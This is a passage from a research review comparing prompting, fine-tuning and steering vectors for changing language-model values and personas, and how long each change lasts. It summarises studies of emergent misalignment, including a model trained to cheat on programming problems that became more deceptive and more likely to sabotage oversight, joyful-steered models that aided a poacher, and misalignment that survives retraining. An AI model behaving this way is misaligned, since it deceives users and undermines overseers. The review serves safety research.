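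The weights may also affect where misalignment appears. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned models were less harmful on prompts that were less similar to the training data. Neither steering study tested for this, so it is unclear whether a constant vector causes harm more evenly across prompts.

### Does the effect go beyond advice?

Critics argue that "broad" overstates these findings. In the first GPT-4o experiments, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the selected questions but only 5.7% of the time on questions fixed in advance, close to the 5.2% for a model trained to comply with harmful requests. The much higher rates in small open models came from training them on bad advice and then testing them on questions that mostly invite advice. These critics think the models learned to give bad advice on any subject, which is a narrower change than general misalignment.

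Askin and colleagues tested this by separating a prompt's subject from its task. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), fine-tuned a model on harmful answers for each combination, and tested it on all the others. Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. It spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both can involve telling a user what to do.

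Format also affects how much misalignment appears. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average when the training data was in code format instead of advice format. At test time, code format had the opposite effect. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more misaligned when asked to answer in a Python template. The length of the training answers can also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that length differences explained much of why good examples seemed to undo the misalignment so quickly.

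Soligo, Turner and colleagues reply that moving from recommending the wrong vitamin to recommending a pyramid scheme or a murder is already a large jump, even if all of these count as advice. Summarizing a mathematics passage gives a misaligned model less room for harm than answering a question about a risky investment, and Askin and colleagues found more misalignment on prompts that a judge had rated as offering more room. Weak transfer to summaries could therefore be partly due to how little room for harm the test leaves.

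Resemblance to the training task does matter, as the objection says. In the artificial sequences, brief training on the "misaligned" rule for one task raised use of that rule by 84 to 93 points on the same task in all five domains, but by about 0 to 78 points on other tasks. The data contained no harmful content or villainous characters, so this pattern of spread can occur without an evil persona.

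But the objection doesn't cover all the evidence. Domingues and colleagues found shifts in discrimination and deception, which aren't forms of bad advice, although they excluded test items by subject, not by task. Wang and colleagues also tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it deceived more often and was more likely to sabotage oversight. Its toxic persona feature had also become more active.

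## Direct comparisons of the three methods

Separate experiments are a poor basis for comparing the methods because each uses different models, targets and intervention strengths. A few studies have run prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering on the same models with the same targets. In the largest, a prompt written for each target gave the best balance between the intended change and damage to other behaviour. But the wording of a prompt could matter as much as the choice of method, and some side effects seem to come from the target rather than the method.

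### Twenty-three methods on two Gemma models

Yang and colleagues used their benchmark, SteerScope, to test 19 kinds of activation steering, two kinds of prompt, LoRA and SFT on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The aim is to make the model bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary requests. The 500 concepts come from a public list of features found in Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders. A judge model scores how clearly the concept appears, from 0 to 2.

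Eleven measures track what else changes. The judge scores fluency and whether the answer still addresses the request. Standard tests cover knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, formatting instructions and common misconceptions. Two measures record social bias, and two more record how often the model answers harmful requests and refuses harmless ones. The composite side effect is the average loss on all eleven, each as a fraction of its scale:

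$$S = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{b_j - a_j}{s_j}$$

Here $b_j$ and $a_j$ are the scores on measure $j$ before and after the intervention, and $s_j$ is the length of the scale. The subtraction is reversed for measures such as bias, where a lower score is better. A composite of 0.10 means an average loss of ten points on a hundred-point scale.

On both models, every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompts written for each concept also had a larger composite side effect. Heyman and Vandeputte's token-specific steering, which was designed to imitate prompts, was a strong competitor when applied in every layer. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12 respectively.

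A narrower test would have favoured token-specific steering over written prompts. SteerScope builds on *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which combines concept expression, relevance and fluency into one score. Prompting came first and fine-tuning second in *AxBench*, but in SteerScope token-specific steering beat the written prompts on that score for both models (a gain of 0.95 against 0.84 on the 2B model, and 1.18 against 1.03 on the 9B model). Most of the damage from steering was on measures outside that score. On the 9B model, steering lost only 0.20 points of relevance and 0.10 of fluency, each out of 2, so the other nine measures must have fallen by about 13 points out of 100 on average for SteerScope's composite to reach 0.12. This estimate is rough because the relevance and fluency figures come from a separate test on 50 concepts.

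The table shows the 2B model's results on that separate test. Each adjustable method ran at the strength that gave its best combined score. The last two columns are averages over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Target gain, English | Relevance lost, English | Target gain, other languages | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.03 | 0.20 |
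| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 1.12 | 0.47 |
| SFT (13 concepts only) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Token-specific steering, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 1.34 | 0.58 |
| Average-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

For each point gained on the target in English, the written prompts lost 0.12 points of relevance, LoRA 0.28, token-specific steering 0.37, SFT 0.58 and the average-difference vector 0.84. The average-difference vector lost slightly less relevance in total than LoRA, but it had less than a third of LoRA's effect on the target.

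### Why the prompt's wording matters

The fixed prompt lost more relevance per point of gain than LoRA did, so the good result for written prompts doesn't extend to prompting in general. On the 9B model, the fixed prompt and token-specific steering had similar target gains (1.45 and 1.41), but the prompt lost 0.51 points of relevance to the request, while steering lost 0.20. Steering also lost some fluency, which the prompt didn't.

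The likely reason is that the fixed prompt tells the model to include the concept even if the result "does not make sense". A language model wrote the other prompts, which contain milder instructions to include the concept even where it seems out of context. The example answers for training came from a request to work the concept in, even if that made the answer somewhat less coherent. Some loss of relevance is therefore part of the task in SteerScope, whatever the method, because an answer about boiling points that also has to mention medieval castles, for example, will stray from the question.

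LoRA and SFT were also at a disadvantage because Yang and colleagues trained them only on answers that contained the concept. This data had no examples of when to leave an answer alone, which the held ratings provided in Nie and colleagues' data. The large relevance loss under SFT may reflect the one-sided training data more than the weight updates themselves.

### Other languages and other weightings

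Side effects generally grew when requests were not in English, while the intended effect often remained. Of the 13 methods that worked well enough on the 2B model to compare, 11 reduced relevance more outside English and 9 reduced fluency more. The average-difference vector's target gain stayed at 0.31, but its relevance loss more than doubled and its fluency loss rose from 0.26 to 0.58. A company that tested its study assistant only in English could therefore underestimate the side effects for pupils who write in Spanish.

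On the 9B model, relevance loss also rose from 0.19 to 0.51 with LoRA, but only from 0.04 to 0.08 with written prompts. On the 2B model, SFT's relevance loss hardly changed, but its target gain fell by a quarter, so its off-target ratio got worse too.

The composite weights all eleven measures equally. To test how much the result depends on that choice, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method, at any strength, beat the written prompts on both the target and the composite. When all sets of weights were equally likely, no other method did in 99.8% of draws on the 2B model and 99.9% on the 9B model. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, the figures dropped to 88.6% and 92.1%. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects could therefore find a better method than prompting.

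Which method does best depends on the side effect. Yang and colleagues ranked the methods separately on each measure, and the rankings agreed only partly on the 2B model and more closely on the 9B model. The main exception on the 9B model was the ranking for false refusals, which correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others. Methods that preserved knowledge and fluency didn't reliably avoid refusing harmless requests, so a composite score is a poor guide to that risk.

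The test is also limited as a comparison of whole curves, because the written prompts supply only one point on the graph. It shows that prompting was not beaten on both measures, which is a weaker result than being best at every strength. Prompts can't easily reach the higher target scores that steering reached, and their side effects at those scores are unknown.

### Emotions and personality traits

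Emotions and personality traits are closer to values than SteerScope's concepts are. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, SFT, DPO and steering vectors on both. The emotions included joy, anger, fear and sadness, and the traits were the Big Five. They controlled strength with words such as "slightly" or "intensely" in prompts, the number of training steps in fine-tuning, and the multiplier in steering.

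The table shows results for emotions in Llama 3.1 8B. The second column is the share of open-ended answers in which GPT-4o recognised the intended emotion. The third is how often Llama picked that emotion when asked how it felt in a multiple-choice question.

| Method | Intended emotion in open answers | Intended emotion in self-report | Fluency (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
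| Instruction | 74.6% | 100% | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| SFT | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Vector in two middle layers | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Vector in all layers | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Strong instruction with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Stronger vector in all layers | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The first four interventions in the table are almost equally strong in open answers, so they allow a rare comparison of side effects at matched strength. Coherence fell by 0.1 with the instruction, 0.4 with SFT, and 0.7 to 0.8 with the vectors. DPO produced less of the target emotion than SFT, and its text was less coherent. A vector could outdo the best prompt, but only at a strength that ruined the text.

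However, the order of prompting and SFT varies across models. In Qwen3 4B, a mild instruction with examples produced the intended emotion in 86.7% of answers, and SFT did so in 84.6%. SFT's text was more coherent, scoring 3.7 compared with 3.2 for the prompt and 4.3 for the unchanged model. Vectors again did worst. One that produced the emotion in 71.9% of answers reduced coherence to 1.9.

Five of the paper's authors also compared pairs of answers from the Llama model. They ranked the methods in broadly the same order as GPT-4o did, but with smaller gaps, and they agreed with one another moderately. Because the raters were part of the research team, their comparisons are a check on GPT-4o's judgments and not independent evidence.

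For personality, the ranking depended on the test. SFT and DPO shifted extraversion strongly on a multiple-choice questionnaire but less in written responses to everyday situations. On the written responses, a steering vector applied to a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt. When prompts included examples, nearly every response received the maximum extraversion score. This is a drawback because even an outgoing person may be quiet at a funeral, and a model that is equally extraverted everywhere has lost some ability to respond to the situation.

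### When prompting spills over more

One method can produce better text while another causes less spillover into other traits. *Memory Inception* (2026) reports how far each method moved the intended Big Five trait on a questionnaire and how far the other traits drifted. The paper is mainly about a method that edits the stored keys and values that attention reads, but it also tests prompts and CAA vectors for comparison. The figures here are for Llama 3.1 8B.

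| Target trait | Method | Change in target | Drift in other traits | Off-target ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Prompt | 0.6 | 0.350 | 0.58 |
| Openness | CAA vector | 0.3 | 0.050 | 0.17 |
| Conscientiousness | Prompt | 0.3 | 0.625 | 2.08 |
| Conscientiousness | CAA vector | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.06 |

When the target trait was conscientiousness, the vector changed it slightly more than the prompt did but changed the other traits far less. Weaker steering therefore can't explain the vector's smaller side effects. A prompt that describes a conscientious person may lead the model to imitate a whole character, including how agreeable or anxious that person is, while the vector may change something narrower.

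However, the target changes are small and come from a questionnaire. A vector could leave ratings of other traits unchanged and still harm free text, as the emotion experiment suggests. But the result is evidence against prompting being the cleanest method for every kind of side effect. For the study assistant, spillover into other values matters as much as fluency, and SteerScope doesn't measure that spillover.

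### Side effects of the target and side effects of the method

Some side effects are target-driven, meaning they come from the trait researchers want to induce, and others are method-driven, meaning they come from the method used to induce it. For example, a joyful assistant may be more willing to help with anything, including harmful requests, whether a prompt or a steering vector made it joyful. This effect would be target-driven. If steering vectors make text less coherent whatever emotion they induce, the loss of coherence is method-driven.

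A comparison can separate the two if it covers several targets and several methods. Let $D_{t,m}$ be the change in one off-target behaviour when method $m$ brings about target $t$ at a fixed strength. It can be split into three parts:

$$D_{t,m} = T_t + M_m + I_{t,m}$$

$T_t$ is what target $t$ contributes under every method, $M_m$ is what method $m$ contributes for every target, and $I_{t,m}$ is what is specific to combining target $t$ with method $m$.

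Suppose that the share of harmful requests a model refuses changes as follows, in percentage points:

| Target | Prompt | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | −10 | −14 |
| Anger | 0 | −4 |

Joy lowers refusals by 10 points more than anger does with either method, and the vector lowers them by 4 points more than the prompt does for either emotion. These two differences account for all four results. If the vector for joy had lowered refusals by 25 points instead of 14, the extra 11 points would be specific to the combination of joy and the vector. This breakdown assumes that the prompt and the vector produce each emotion equally strongly. If the vector made the model more joyful than the prompt did, its additional effect could be target-driven too.

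Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured these side effects with TrustLLM, a collection of tests on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. The vector for joy raised the success rate of jailbreak attempts and lowered refusals, and prompting for joy caused the same weakness. In one test, a user who wanted to poach protected species asked where to find them. The unchanged model declined, while the joyful one began its reply by saying it would be happy to share the information. Joy seems to reduce safety by making the model more cooperative, and switching from a vector to a prompt wouldn't by itself avoid the problem. Vectors and prompts also both worsened explicit ethical judgements.

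The anger vector made the model's language more toxic, but it also made the model somewhat less likely to reveal private information. Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest that this is because angry answers are shorter and include more refusals.

Several effects appeared with only one method:

- A vector for agreeableness made the model agree with stereotypes more often.
- SFT towards neuroticism weakened its resistance to jailbreaks.
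- A prompt for openness improved its awareness of privacy.

Each of these results concerns one trait, so they are examples of $I_{t,m}$, not of $M_m$, and should not be read as general properties of vectors, SFT or prompts. The loss of coherence under vectors is a better candidate for an effect of the method, because it is averaged over several emotions and appeared in two models. Some isolated effects are also likely to be noise, given five traits, several methods and more than a dozen tests.

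Scoring errors can look like target-driven side effects. TrustLLM uses other language models to judge some answers, and these can misgrade strongly emotional ones. In one case, a model made to express joy correctly questioned a stereotype, but the judge marked the answer wrong because so much of it was about the happy events after the fall of the Berlin Wall. Automatic scripts also failed on answers that added an emotional explanation to a simple yes or no. Errors like these would appear with any method that made the model's answers emotional enough.

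*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) measured side effects when models rewrote texts to change simple properties, such as reading level. The side effects were unrequested changes in other properties, such as length. Changing the prompts didn't solve the problem. Reinforcement learning brought the results closer to the requests, but side effects remained. The study didn't include steering vectors.

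A target-driven side effect may appear under several ordinary methods because the model usually connects two behaviours, but suitable training can sometimes separate them. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, for example, a training penalty kept bad medical advice from spreading to other subjects.

### Which targets suit steering

The target also affects how well a method works. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They built each steering vector from 200 examples and added it at a single layer. Their methods section also lists fine-tuning, but they report results only for steering and prompting. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it showed the intended behaviour.

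| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering matched prompting on dispositions but did much worse on targets that need specific knowledge. Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can change how a model speaks but can't supply the facts of a scientist's life. Alternatively, one layer and ten contrasting prompts per behaviour may have been too little for a complex character. The study didn't try other layers, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. A value such as Achievement is more like a personality trait than a public figure, so the gap between steering and prompting should be smaller for values.

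Even so, steered answers were much less relevant and coherent than prompted ones. Across all behaviours, steered answers averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, one of which was a GPT-4 model. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. These averages include trials at the highest steering strengths, where coherence approached zero, so they may overstate the damage at a well-chosen strength. They also combine all five kinds of behaviour, so they don't allow a separate comparison of answer quality for personality traits, where the two methods were about equally strong.

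As the steering strength rose, the intended behaviour first became clearer and then faded, while relevance and coherence kept falling. Beyond the point where the behaviour is clearest, a stronger vector does more damage and has less of the intended effect, so there is no reason to use those settings. Engineers also can't find that point from the vector alone. The distance between the positive and negative examples in the model's activations had almost no correlation with how well steering worked (−0.05).

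### Steering and prompting in summaries

Summaries are a stricter test of side effects, because every claim in a summary should come from the source. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) used steering vectors and prompts to change the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. It covered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

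In Llama 1B, the smallest of the Llama models, unsteered news summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. A prompt asking for an optimistic tone raised this to 0.27. Steering with a vector instead raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2.

Prompting had a negligible effect on the quality of the summaries, while the damage from steering depended on its strength. In Llama 8B, the similarity between steered summaries and reference summaries stayed stable up to a strength of about 1.5 for sentiment, then fell. If the 1B model behaves similarly, a vector about as strong as the prompt would do little measurable harm, and most of the damage would come from steering further than the prompt can. Steering would then look worse in comparisons at high strength than in comparisons at matched strength. But this inference is uncertain, because smaller models lost quality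 at lower strengths.

Too much steering damaged the summaries in two stages. At first, the model invented facts that suited the target. A positive vector could add happy events that weren't in the article, and a negative one could add bad events. At higher strengths, the text broke down into repeated words associated with the target. Invented facts were more common when steering sentiment than when steering readability, probably because a change in style doesn't need new content. Fluency scores wouldn't reflect the invented facts, since a false sentence can still be fluent.

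Spillover between the four properties was limited. Steering Qwen 32B towards toxicity made its summaries more negative, but steering it towards negative sentiment didn't make them more toxic. That fits a target-driven explanation, because toxic text is usually negative, but negative text, such as sad news, needn't be toxic. Braun and colleagues found few other effects, but they measured only a handful of properties, and the source article restricts what a summary can contain. Their result is therefore compatible with the dozens of side effects that Ong and colleagues found in open conversation.

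Combining prompting with steering gave the strongest control. In Gemma 12B, a steering vector needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by half a point on its own, but only 0.5 with a suitable prompt. At moderate strengths, the combination gave the best balance between control and text quality, but above a strength of 1 it could damage the text more than steering alone.

### How far the comparisons reach

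Fine-tuning's position in these rankings is the least certain, because SteerScope tested LoRA and SFT at only one strength each, compared with up to 14 for most steering methods. Scaling the trained LoRA update would have given results across a range of strengths, and a weaker update might have preserved more relevance. The emotion experiment did vary the length of training. SFT's effect grew fairly smoothly with more training while text quality stayed high, but DPO was much less predictable.

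The amount of training data also matters. With 144 labelled answers per concept, LoRA raised the combined SteerScope score on the 9B model by 0.69. In a separate test with 24 labelled answers, LoRA raised the score by only 0.09, while the written prompts, which need no training answers, raised it by 1.06. The two tests sampled text differently, but the large gap between LoRA's two gains suggests that fine-tuning can look weak because it had too few examples.

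Few of the targets in these comparisons are values. SteerScope's concepts are mostly topics, and making a model bring up an unrelated topic disrupts its answer in a way that changing a value, such as making it care less about success, might not. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's advice experiment and Nie and colleagues' survey experiment did target values, but neither measured all the side effects that SteerScope covers for each method.

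Model size could also change the ranking. Most of these comparisons used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. In the summaries, larger models withstood strong steering better, which would favour steering vectors. But prompting improved even more with size, from weaker than steering in small models to about equal in large ones.

Nearly all the scores for target change and text quality come from language-model judges. Wu and colleagues compared one such judge with five people who each rated 30 steered answers. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the people's, about the same as the correlation among the people's own ratings (0.57). This is good enough to detect large differences averaged over hundreds of concepts, but differences of a tenth of a point between methods are less reliable. A judge's errors won't cancel out between methods if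 it misrates a particular style, such as the repetitive text of a strongly steered model or the exaggerated character a prompt can produce.

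## What remains after the intervention ends

A deleted prompt can still influence the rest of a conversation, and fine-tuning can leave traces that later training doesn't fully remove. How long a change lasts depends on what happens afterward, so persistence can mean four different things.

Persistence after removal is what remains of the change after engineers remove the intervention. Persistence across contexts is whether the change holds late in a long conversation, or on requests unlike those the engineers had in mind. Persistence under challenge is whether the model keeps a changed answer when a user disputes it. Persistence under further training is whether the change survives when developers fine-tune the model on something else. A change can persist in one sense but not another. For example, a model trained to speak as a historical figure may do so reliably but give up the figure's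 mistaken views the first time a user objects.

### What removal means for each method

Deleting the prompt, switching off the steering vector or detaching the LoRA adapter restores the original model for new conversations, while a full weight update stays until the developer reloads a saved copy. Easy removal is a drawback for a developer who wants a safeguard to last. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Persona Unlearning* that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its prompts and steering vectors, whereas a change to the weights stays in place.

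After the intervention ends, an ongoing conversation still contains the assistant's earlier answers. The model processes them again before each new answer, so if the assistant told a pupil not to worry about a prize, it may keep giving similar advice.

Steering can also leave a trace in the model's cache of keys and values for earlier tokens. Deleting a prompt or detaching an adapter invalidates the cache, so the server normally rebuilds it by running the unmodified model over the transcript. Switching off a steering vector changes neither the text nor the weights, so the server may keep the cache the steered model produced.

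### Deleting a prompt in the middle of a conversation

Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, measured what happens when a persona prompt disappears but the conversation stays. The study began by accident when an always-on assistant called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, suddenly referred to Paul as someone else. The software supplied the persona prompt only when a session started, so on every later turn the model received the whole conversation and a general system prompt, but not the persona prompt.

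In the experiments that followed, the outcome depended on what came just before the test. After a conversation with a human that often referred to the persona, none of 20 sessions showed signs of losing it. When a single automated status check replaced that conversation, all 10 sessions showed such signs. In most of them the agent treated Paul as a third party, and in some it answered the user with the code word meant for the status check. Restoring the prompt brought the persona back in 10 of 10 sessions. With the prompt present on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed, even after up to 15 status checks.

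Text written under a prompt can therefore carry the prompt's effect forward, but not reliably. The effect can also disappear unnoticed. In 10 sessions without the prompt, the user's message didn't mention Paul by name and the agent replied normally, but when the user then asked who was speaking, it identified itself as Claude every time. The result of 0 in 20 counts only visible signs of losing the persona, so it may overstate how much of the persona survived.

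The study covers one model and one persona. The general system prompt, more than 27,000 characters long, also remained in place and pulled the model towards a different identity, so a study assistant with no other instructions might keep its old attitude for longer. An assistant could also change its name without changing its values, for example by calling itself Claude while continuing to play down marks.

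### Switching off a vector

The closest evidence for steering comes from *Where is the Mind?* (2026), which tested the key-value cache separately from the text. Qwen 3 32B first processed a conversation in which an assistant had drifted into presenting itself as a conscious being. The experimenters then took the keys and values stored in 16 layers for the assistant's earlier words and shifted them by about 15% towards the ordinary assistant persona. They did not change the text or steer any new tokens.

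When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in 10 of 10 answers before the edit and a "language model" in 10 of 10 after it. On 12 other questions, a judge's average score for the conscious persona fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

A vector could therefore keep influencing a conversation through the cache after the code stops adding it. Rebuilding the cache would remove this influence but keep the text the model wrote while steered. The experiment doesn't show how much that text would contribute, because its text existed before the edit. To find out, an experimenter could let a steered model write several answers, switch off the vector, and compare the model's next answers with the cache kept and with it rebuilt.

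### Long conversations

A prompt can also lose its effect while it is still in place. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that prompted personas faded over long dialogues. The models' personality scores moved away from those expected of the persona and towards those of a model with no persona. The dialogues fit within the models' context windows. Gemma 3 4B's longest was about 64,000 tokens, half the model's limit.

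The side effects of a persona prompt may last longer than a typical chat. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) gave eight models a persona prompt and measured how far it changed choices unrelated to the persona's traits. It measured this at the first, fifth and tenth answers, with ordinary shopping questions in between. At the tenth answer, the change was still present in all eight models. It had clearly shrunk in only one, to 0.45, which was nine times the smallest change the study treated as meaningful.

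If a prompt's effects depended only on its share of attention, the intended effect and the side effects would weaken together as a conversation grew. These two studies don't show whether this happens, because ten short answers add far less text than a dialogue of tens of thousands of tokens, and neither study tracks both kinds of effect over the same conversations.

### Trained and prompted pathology

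Fine-tuned changes can carry over to other languages, as the comparison on Gemma models showed, and from one kind of answer to another. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B to choose actions typical of depression or paranoia. Each condition had 1,000 training examples, which described everyday situations, such as a party invitation, with two healthy and two unhealthy responses. The model learned to output only the number of an unhealthy response. For comparison, they trained other copies to choose healthy responses.

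The training also changed how the models completed ordinary sentences. After the words "I feel", the most likely continuations in the healthy Llama model included "grateful" (40%) and "excited" (9%). In the depressed model, they were "tired" (8%), "sad" (5%) and "nothing" (4%). The probabilities that Qwen assigned to unhealthy questionnaire answers show that the effects were fairly specific to the condition.

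| Training | Depression questionnaire | Paranoia questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy choices | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressed choices | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid choices | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Generally negative choices | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Some of the change carried over to unrelated text. On factual sentences, such as one about the capital of France, the KL divergence between the healthy and unhealthy models' predictions was 25% to 57% of what it was on personal sentences. Nie and colleagues' survey adapters also learned to output single digits, so their effect on ordinary writing may be wider than a questionnaire can measure.

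Milano and Marocco then told the original Qwen model to act paranoid. It kept breaking character by adding notes that an AI doesn't really experience paranoia and advice to seek professional help. When asked whether people were trying to harm it, the fine-tuned model described a boss giving it the silent treatment and friends spreading rumours, without adding any disclaimers.

This comparison suggests that the trained behaviour is less tied to an instruction and less likely to alternate with the default assistant's behaviour. The evidence is weak because it rests on examples rather than counts. The two methods also weren't matched in strength, and a prompt that forbade disclaimers might have produced a more consistent character.

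### Does a role-playing model treat its claims as true?

A model can stay in character and still abandon a claim when questioned. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Athenian chronicler. For each, they wrote 120 statements that are false today but that the person would probably have accepted. One statement for Darwin is that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light. They also wrote matching false statements that the person would have rejected.

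They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B these personas in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character, the era and the limits of the person's knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers gave biographical facts without naming the person.
- Persona fine-tuning used SFT with LoRA on 300 answers written in character.
- Open Character Training used DPO to teach a written description of the character, then trained the model on its own in-character descriptions of itself.

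For comparison, they tested emergently misaligned models trained on bad medical advice.

The models generally adopted the personas. Llama identified itself as the character in 100% of answers with the system prompt and 98.4% after persona fine-tuning. With 32 biographical facts, it did so in only 50.4%, because it often failed to recognise the less famous people.

#### The truth probe

To look inside the models, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a linear probe on 800 true and 800 false statements. The probe reads the residual stream $h$ at a statement's last token and computes a score $s = w \cdot h + c$, where $w$ and $c$ are the values that best separate true statements from false ones. Scores from different models aren't directly comparable, so the researchers rescaled them:

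$$z = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

On the rescaled score, the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one is at 1. Suppose that before rescaling, false statements average −2 and true ones average 2. If training moves a false claim from −2 to −1.8, its rescaled score rises by 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. A move from −2 to −0.88 would raise it by 0.28.

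The experimenters ran two behavioural tests alongside the probe. In the first, they inserted a false claim as the model's previous answer, replied that many experts disagree, and recorded whether the model defended the claim. In the second, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Training | Rise in probe score | False claims defended | Follow-up answers consistent with the claim |
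|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice (emergent misalignment) | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe figure for Open Character Training is a rise relative to the matching false statements, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two.

Persona fine-tuning changed the weights, but its effect was shallow. When challenged, the model usually withdrew the false claim, often while still speaking as the character. In 64.9% of cases, it defended claims that are true today and that the person would have accepted, so it wasn't giving way to every objection. The model's evaluation also included the persona's system prompt, which should have helped it stay committed. Models given only the prompt or the biographical facts defended even fewer false claims.

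Open Character Training went deeper. The Llama models it produced denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

#### How far the numbers can be trusted

The contrast between 0.05 and 0.28 overstates the difference, because 0.28 covers only denials of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible, the category that changed most. Averaged over all 13 categories tested in the misaligned Llama model, including the neutral ones, the rise is about 0.11. The 56% figure for claims defended, however, covers all 13 categories.

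The misaligned models also often defended simple factual errors, and the categories they defended most weren't consistently those with the largest increases in probe scores. Part of the 56% may therefore be a general tendency to stick to an earlier answer. This tendency can't explain all of it, though, because the misaligned Llama model defended only 35% of true statements.

The probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds, or how likely it is to appear in text, rather than to whether the model believes it. Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction that separates true from false. In Llama, the directions before and after emergent misalignment had a cosine similarity of 0.58, compared with about 0.97 for persona fine-tuning. The researchers therefore trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. When they used the original model's probe instead, the rise in the atrocity categories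 was larger, so the rotation doesn't explain the rise.

The amount of training doesn't explain the difference either. Sturgeon and colleagues trained models to speak as the mathematician Ada Lovelace, using the same settings and number of examples as for the misaligned models. After training on 7,049 examples, the Lovelace version of Llama defended 3.3% of its false claims, while the misaligned version defended 45.8%. Probe scores rose by 0.17 for the Lovelace version and 0.44 for the misaligned version.

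Two weight updates of the same size can differ greatly in how much they change what the model treats as true, and a shallow update can have an effect similar to a prompt's. The study didn't include steering vectors, so it doesn't show where they would fall on this scale.

### Undoing emergent misalignment by retraining

Deep changes can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and trained it further on good answers. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce its misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice, though unrelated to the original training, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

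The subject of the good data also made little difference in other models. Askin and colleagues retrained misaligned models on good answers from each of their 12 combinations of subject and task. Most combinations brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it, so realignment spread more evenly than misalignment had.

A retrained model can score low on the standard questions and still differ from the original. Wang and colleagues tested a broader set of 179 prompts and found that some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps of retraining. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The researchers suggest that unrelated good data mainly suppresses the spread of the bad habit, while good data on the same subject does more to remove the habit itself.

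Prompts that resemble the original training can expose remaining side effects. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. The model seemed almost fully aligned on the standard questions. When a system prompt told it to write its answers as a Python string, as in a coding task, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41%, or roughly 10 answers in 2,400. In one model, the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

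#### Can the misalignment come back?

Further training on bad data can make a realigned model misaligned again. *An Emergent Mirage* trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, the second round of risky advice didn't misalign the model. But this apparent protection, like the speed of realignment, came at least partly from the safe answers being longer. When the experimenters made the lengths similar, the second round could misalign a realigned model.

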